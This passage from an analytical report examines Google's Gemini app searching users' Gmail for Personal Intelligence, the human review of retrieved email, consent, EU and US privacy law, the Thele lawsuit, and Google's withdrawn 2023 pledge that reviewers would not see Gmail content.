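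Google doesn't say whether the three years start with the chat or the review. Suppose a reviewer reads Ms Brandt's October chat in January 2027, and Ms Brandt deletes the chat a month later. If Google counts from the review, it could keep the copy until January 2030, more than three years after her appointment.

Even if no one has reviewed the chat, Google tells users who want to remove a fact from Gemini to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. Otherwise, Gemini could find the fact again in a remaining chat or the connected app. Deletion also can't undo past training, since Google promises only to stop using the deleted chats for "future product improvement". Google may also keep some data longer than usual for security, fraud prevention or legal reasons.

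### Whether users give informed consent

Consent is meaningful only if people know what they are agreeing to and can refuse. Google can reasonably argue that both conditions hold for users who connect Gmail. The app works without Gmail connected. Personal Intelligence is off until the user opts in, and the setup screen offers "Don't connect" as well as "Connect all". When Google launched the feature, it disconnected Gmail for people who had previously linked it to the app, so they had to decide again.

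Google also discloses human review on its Connected Apps page, along with the warning about confidential information. A user who reads that page and then connects Gmail has little basis for claiming that Google hid the practice.

This is a good defence of giving Gemini access to Gmail, but a weaker one of human review, because users can't accept the access and refuse the review. Google does offer a separate choice for voice recordings. The bundling also extends beyond the Gemini app. Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, objects that people who want Gemini's features in Docs and Sheets have to accept them in Gmail too.

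Google sets a stricter standard for outside developers who use its customers' data. Digital Inspiration's *Google API Services Usage Disclosure*, a developer's summary of Google's rules, states that people may not read a user's data without "affirmative agreement to view specific messages, files, or other data". Under a rule like that, a reviewer would have to ask Ms Brandt before reading the clinic's email, and a general warning when she connected Gmail would not be enough.

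As of March 2026, Personal Intelligence was available only to subscribers, who also had to leave the Keep Activity setting on, so they gave Google data as well as money. The German blog *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* instead describes users as exchanging their data for a cheap service, and adds that a switch has replaced the licence that nobody reads. Some people may think that exchange is fair for an assistant that finds their bills.

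Users also can't easily foresee which emails they are agreeing to share, because Gemini can search Gmail without being asked. But in its troubleshooting advice for the Workspace connection, Google tells people to ask for something from Workspace "explicitly" in every new conversation. That may describe how the connection works without Personal Intelligence, but a reader could easily conclude that Gemini searches email only when asked. Ms Brandt would then have no reason to expect the clinic's email in a chat about a free morning.

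O'Shei argues that human review of chats containing Gmail content makes every connected folder "an active privacy exposure". This overstates the problem, since most emails may never enter a chat, though users can't tell in advance which ones will.

The choice is harder still because connecting a mailbox also gives Gemini access to future messages. A warning against entering confidential information helps someone typing a question, who knows what it contains. Google tells users that Gemini will have access to new data, but it can't tell them what that data will be. Ms Brandt, for example, might have connected Gmail in the spring, when it held mostly receipts, and started seeing a skin doctor in the autumn.

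Users also cannot follow the warning about confidential information without giving up an assistant they want largely for confidential things. Even if only one email in a thousand were confidential, a mailbox of 10,000 would contain about ten confidential emails, and Google offers no way to connect only the rest.

Users who read the help page before connecting Gmail have given fairly informed consent to Gemini's use of their mail. They have not consented in the same sense to a contractor reading a particular email, because they could not predict which email would be reviewed or refuse human review separately.

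### The people who wrote the emails

People who email Gemini users have agreed to even less. When Dr Amari's clinic sent Ms Brandt an appointment reminder, it could not have known that she had connected Gmail to an AI assistant. The clinic can't exclude its messages from her chats or delete them from her activity. Even perfect consent from her would have covered only her own interests.

When Gemini retrieves an email and Google selects the chat for review, nobody who knows the sender judges whether the sender would mind. The sender also can't work out who might read it. Google might answer that people who send a letter always risk the recipient letting others see it, but the recipient knows the sender and can judge what the sender would mind.

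The harm depends on who sent the email. A friend who describes the end of a marriage expects discretion, though the law may not require it. A client who sends bank statements to an accountant relies on a professional duty. An accountant who receives them in a personal Gmail account connected to Gemini may break that duty without noticing, and the client would probably never find out. The German blogger sensibly advises anyone who has connected a private account containing work mail to check what they have turned on.

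In the October notice, Google asks users to respect other people's rights by getting permission before recording someone in a live chat and by uploading only content they have permission to use. It gives no similar instruction about emails that Gemini finds by itself. Such an instruction would be hard to write, since users would need permission from every person and company that had ever emailed them.

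### Google's legal grounds in the EU and the UK

Under EU and UK data protection law, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Google names four for the Gemini app. It relies on its contract with the user to answer questions, including by using data from connected services. It relies on "legitimate interests", its own and other people's, to improve its products, develop models and investigate abuse. It cites legal obligations for things like government requests, and consent for certain features, including Memory and the use of voice recordings to improve its services.

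Ordinary human review fits best under legitimate interests, since Google gives "using chats to improve models and Gemini Apps' responses for safety and accuracy" as an example. Google does not claim that European users consent to this use of their email, so it does not make the German blogger's argument that the practice is legally clean because the user has flipped a switch.

Users can withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason. If a company instead relies on legitimate interest to process their data, they can object, but the company can continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh users' interests. Google lets users send an objection through its help centre or from the menu below an answer in the Gemini app.

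A company that relies on legitimate interest must also show that its interest is lawful and real, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted in an opinion that companies can in principle develop AI models on this basis if they pass this test. The opinion was general and did not assess Gemini. Google might have the most trouble showing necessity, because it could do much of the reviewers' work with invented inboxes, volunteers and automated graders.

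Google says it also relies on legitimate interests when, to respond to a request, it processes personal data about other people that the user has "given" to Gemini. Its example is a request "to summarise an email from a named contact". That wording fits if Ms Brandt asks for a summary of the clinic's email, but it fits less well if Gemini finds the email while looking for a free morning, because she hasn't knowingly given Gemini the email.

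The passage covers only the use of data to answer the request. To improve its services, Google relies on a broader category, "your Gemini Apps information", which includes information from connected apps. Dr Amari's name and the clinic's message therefore count as Ms Brandt's information for this purpose. People like Dr Amari also have a right to object under European law, but they would first need to know that Google had the data.

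The GDPR generally prohibits using data about a person's health, religion or sexual orientation unless a special exception applies, such as explicit consent. A legitimate interest alone is not enough. Google tells users that data from connected apps may concern race, religion and health, but it doesn't name a special exception in its list of legal bases for Gemini. A regulator looking at the clinic's email would probably ask which one applied.

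It is uncertain how many Europeans this affects, since Google's November update to the app did not cover any European country. But Google already lists retrieving emails among the things it does under EU and UK law, so the legal question doesn't depend on that update.

### Thele v. Google

The main American lawsuit over Gemini and Gmail, *Thele v. Google*, concerns Gemini in Gmail and the smart features setting. It does not concern human reviewers or the Gemini app's connection to Gmail, which users opt in to. Two users filed the case as a proposed class action in a federal court in California in November 2025. National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025) reports their allegation that Google turned the setting on for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts around 10 October 2025 without users' consent. In a public statement that November, Google denied changing anyone's settings.

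Judge Noel Wise dismissed the complaint on 7 July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not shown standing, which in a US federal court requires that they have suffered a concrete injury. According to Wen, a lawyer who summarised the decision, the complaint listed sensitive information Gemini "could have" accessed but did not identify any it had actually accessed. The judge also refused to consider an order against future harm, partly because the plaintiffs could turn the feature off.

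The July ruling did not decide whether Google had broken any privacy law. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) notes that the judge gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file an amended complaint. By late September, Google was trying to have a third version of the case permanently dismissed. *Google Looks To Toss 'Implausible' Amended AI Spying Action* (Bowie, 2026) reports that Google argued its privacy policy allows it to collect such data automatically.

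A user who sued over human review could use the activity record, or an answer that quotes an email, to show that the Gemini app had retrieved a particular message. The *Thele* plaintiffs could not show this for Gemini in Gmail. But the user would have connected Gmail voluntarily, so Google could argue that they had agreed. To prove that a reviewer had read the message, the user would need records that only Google has.

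## The 2023 promise that reviewers would not see Gmail content

Google's current terms let human reviewers see email that the Gemini app has retrieved. For about two years from September 2023, Google told users that reviewers would not see their Gmail content.

### The promise from 2023 to 2025

Google first made the promise on 19 September 2023, when the app was still called Bard. That day Google launched extensions, an early form of Connected Apps, which let Bard search a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive. Pinsky (2023), a director of product management at Google, wrote in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* that when people turned on the extensions for these services, their Gmail, Docs and Drive content "is not seen by human reviewers". Pinsky added in the same sentence that Bard did not use this content to show ads and that Google did not train the Bard model on it. Axios'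 *Google's Bard launches fact-check features as AI race continues* (2023) quoted the sentence that day and described it as something Google had "promised".

On 12 October 2023, Laurie Richardson, Google's vice-president for trust and safety, repeated the promise almost word for word in Google's *Our responsible approach to building guardrails for generative AI*. Richardson gave it as an example of the privacy safeguards Google had designed for its AI products.

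Google also put the promise on the app's privacy page, in stricter words. In the version of 30 April 2024, Google (2024) wrote that human reviewers were "not allowed" to access or review personal content that the app got from Workspace. In the version of 19 November, Google (2024) extended this to every extension that connected to a Google service. The pledge was still on Google's page of 2 September 2025. This repetition suggests that the 2023 sentence was more than a careless line in a marketing post.

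By September 2025 the same page also contained the exception for feedback, which let reviewers see "personal content from connected apps". The pledge did not mention this exception.

In 2024 Google called human review "a necessary step of the model improvement process", but by its own account it kept retrieved email out of that review for about two years. This suggests, more strongly than the terms for work accounts do, that Google can run a Gmail connection for consumers without having people read the mail. It doesn't show how good the results were, and Google may have concluded that they weren't good enough.

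Google already required people to save their Gemini activity to connect Gmail while the promise was in force, so it did not create that rule to let reviewers see email. Saving a chat exposed the retrieved email to ordinary review only after Google dropped the promise.

Google also became vaguer about review in general. In 2024 it told users that it picked chats for review at random and used automated tools to help remove details such as email addresses and phone numbers. By September 2025 it had dropped both statements from the page.

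### When Google changed the wording

Google removed the pledge from its privacy page between 2 September 2025 and 30 March 2026. The later date comes from ConductAtlas (2026), which compared copies of the page from 30 March and 9 April. Neither copy includes the question under which Google used to print the pledge. Google instead wrote that Gemini uses data from Connected Apps "per the Gemini Apps Privacy Notice", which allows human review of some of the data Google collects. The 30 March copy carries Google's date of 20 March, so the pledge had probably gone by then.

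The launch of Personal Intelligence most likely prompted the change. Google offered it to paying subscribers in January 2026 and to all US users in March, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026). Google may have updated the privacy notice only after launching the feature, since a separate record from ConductAtlas (2026) dates the notice's first mention of Personal Intelligence to 27 March. However, that record is a machine-written summary, and ConductAtlas may have detected the change late.

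Google then disclosed the new terms in stages. By March, it had warned people with personal accounts that data they shared for Personal Intelligence might be used for "model training and improvement". The warning, on its privacy page for Gmail and related services, *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, did not mention reviewers. By April, Google had disclosed human review of email excerpts for AI Mode. By June, its page about Connected Apps contained the explicit sentence about reviewers that critics quoted in November.

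Meanwhile, Google left the two 2023 blog posts unchanged. A July 2026 copy of Richardson's post has the promise and no correction. For at least a month, and probably about four, Google told readers on one page that reviewers did not see Gmail content and on another that they did.

#### The note of 16 October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Google added a note in brackets to Pinsky's post, directly after the promise. In it, Google says it has added features that let users connect Workspace apps to other Google services. If users turn these features on, Google will use data from those apps to personalise other products and, depending on the user's settings, may also train AI models on it. The note ends with a sentence about human review "in limited circumstances". According to *Der Nachtrag in Klammern*, Richardson's post has a note too, and Google has neither changed nor crossed out the original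 sentence there.

Because Google put the note beside the promise and not at the bottom of the page, anyone who reads the promise now will at least see the correction. But Google doesn't say that the promise has stopped applying to anyone. It calls the note an "update" about "some new features", so readers have to work out that these features can remove the protection they have just read about.

The note cannot have been a response to the GitHub report, which appeared more than three weeks later. It was more likely part of a planned revision, because Google changed its general Privacy Policy on the same day. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that the policy now allows Google to personalise ads using Gmail, Drive and Photos data that users have connected to Google services that show personalised ads.

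#### When review began

Google has not published the date when a reviewer first read an email that Gemini had retrieved. If Google followed its own rule, ordinary review began after 2 September 2025, when the pledge was still on the privacy page. By June 2026, Google was describing review of this data in the present tense. The January 2026 launch is a reasonable guess for when review began.

If reviewers were already reading retrieved email when Personal Intelligence launched in January, and Google did not remove the pledge until March, its privacy page was false in between. The page was accurate if Google removed the pledge at launch or started review only after removing it. A copy of the page from late January or February would show whether the pledge was still there, though only Google could say whether review had started.

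### Whether Google broke its promise

O'Shei makes the charge most directly, writing that Google reversed its "core privacy guarantee" for personal accounts. The charge holds only if the promise had no exceptions, it covered the function people use today, that function has since lost the protection, and Google didn't tell users.

#### How firm the promise was

Google's wording, "not allowed to be accessed or reviewed", had no qualifier such as "generally" or "except" and was about as firm as privacy pages get. O’Shei's paraphrase, a guarantee that reviewers would "never" see these files, goes slightly further than the text. Google wrote in the present tense and gave no end date. It could fairly reply that it was describing how Bard worked in 2023 and that a company may change its product.

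This reply would be stronger if Google had marked the pledge as temporary, as it did with other statements on the same page. In November 2024 it wrote that it "doesn't currently train" its generative models on uploaded files, and that it would be transparent if this changed. It also promised to tell users clearly if it ever used their chats for ads. The pledge about reviewers didn't include the word "currently" or a commitment to announce changes. A careful reader therefore had reason to think the protection for Gmail was more settled than the one for uploads, although Google didn't break a specific promise to notify people.

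#### Whether it is the same function

In 2023 Pinsky suggested asking Bard to find dates for a Grand Canyon trip in Gmail and then look up flights and hotels. Google's current example, asking for restaurants near a hotel the user has booked, is much the same. When Personal Intelligence launched, Techlicious pointed out that people had been able to connect apps since Bard.

Google would probably reply that Personal Intelligence is a new feature with its own terms, and there is some basis for this. Venkatachary contrasts the feature with the earlier "explicit information retrieval", in which users tagged @Gmail to find something like their flight details. Gemini now searches without being told where to look and draws conclusions about the user's life. In June 2026, Google still treated ordinary use of Connected Apps as separate from personalisation based on them.

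The difference is real for Ms Brandt's question about a free morning, which the old extension was not designed to answer from her email. But the critics are right that the function is the same for requests like "@Gmail, when is my skin appointment?" In 2024, the app could have found the clinic's email and given her the time, and Google's rules would have barred reviewers from reading the email. In October 2026, with Gmail connected for Personal Intelligence, she could get the same answer to the same question, but a reviewer could read the email.

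#### Who lost the protection

Google concedes in its October note that the old terms no longer apply to people who turned on Personal Intelligence. It is less clear whether they still apply to people who have not, such as someone who asks Gemini to search Gmail from a country where the feature is unavailable.

Read literally, the note still protects these people, since Google ties training and review to users who "choose to enable these new features". But Google's privacy page of 26 October no longer makes the pledge to anyone. Google applies the same privacy notice to all connected data, whether or not the user has opted in to personalisation, and that notice permits human review.

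If Google still keeps reviewers away from email retrieved in the old way, it can say that it kept its promise for the old feature and offered a new feature on different terms. If it doesn't, the note is misleading, and Google has withdrawn the promise from people who never chose the new feature. Google could say which is true in one sentence on its privacy page.

#### What users were told

Google's best defence is that users who had connected Gmail in 2023 had to connect it again when Google launched Personal Intelligence, so it did not quietly move them onto the new terms.

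When people chose again, they could decide which apps to connect, as Woodward wrote at the launch. The help page now warns them about reviewers, but it is unclear whether the setup screen mentioned reviewers. A person who had used the Gmail extension since 2023 might have taken the new screen for a redesign of a feature they already trusted. To learn that the rule on reviewers had changed, they would have needed to open the help page and remember the old pledge.

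Google has given users more direct notice of other changes to Gemini. In August 2025 it emailed them about updates that included a new setting for audio recordings, and reminded them that human reviewers help to improve its services. A blogger reposted the email as *important updates in gemini apps* (2025). No similar email about Gmail content seems to have surfaced.

O'Shei's charge is therefore too broad in one respect, because Google asked people to opt in again rather than simply reversing the terms for everyone who had connected Gmail. But Google made the promise prominently, withdrew it where few people would look, and left the old sentence uncorrected for months after its own help page contradicted it. People who relied on that sentence have a legitimate complaint, even if Google was entitled to change the product.

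### US law on changed privacy terms

The United States has no general federal privacy law that covers this case. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and consumers cannot sue under it, though many states have similar laws that let consumers sue.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

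The FTC has applied these rules to changed privacy policies since 2004, when it brought a case against Gateway Learning, the maker of the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. Gateway had promised not to share customers' data with other companies. It later rewrote its policy to allow sharing and applied the new terms to data it had already collected. The FTC made a similar allegation in 2023 against the genetic-testing company 1Health, which had widened the list of companies that might receive customers' data without notifying customers whose data it already had.

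On 13 February 2024 the FTC extended this reasoning to AI in a blog post. It warned companies that loosening their data practices, for example by starting to train AI on customers' data, may be unfair or deceptive if they tell people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms. The post is the agency staff's reading of the law, not a binding rule, and the FTC's leadership has changed since then.

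Google's change fits this warning only in part. It was not plainly retroactive, because Google asked people to connect Gmail again and the new terms apply to what Gemini retrieves afterwards. A critic could answer that Gemini may now retrieve an email from 2019, long before these terms existed. Still, Google's users had a new choice to make, unlike Gateway's customers. They could also have avoided the harm by not connecting Gmail, so it would be difficult to argue that the change was unfair.

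A deception case would be stronger because it could rest on the months in 2026 when the promise remained uncorrected in two official posts while Google's help page described human review. The FTC has long held that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim, so Google could not rely on the help page alone. Google would probably reply that nobody deciding whether to connect Gmail to Gemini in 2026 would reasonably rely on a three-year-old post about Bard. That is a decent answer for most users, but a weaker one for someone who found the post by searching for whether people at Google can read their email.

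In 2010 Google used Gmail users' information to launch a social network called Buzz, although it had promised to ask for consent before using personal data for a new purpose. To settle the FTC's charges, it accepted a 20-year order in 2011 that forbids it to misrepresent how it protects users' privacy. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million over the FTC's allegation that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking cookies.

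The order makes any deception case more serious for Google, because the FTC can seek fines for breaches of an order but usually can't for a first violation of Section 5. The order is less useful against human review itself. It requires Google to get users' express consent before some new kinds of sharing with third parties, but contractors who handle data only for Google and on its instructions don't count as third parties. Most outside reviewers would probably be contractors of this kind.

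By early December 2026, no US regulator or member of Congress appeared to have responded publicly to Google's confirmation that reviewers may see Gmail content.
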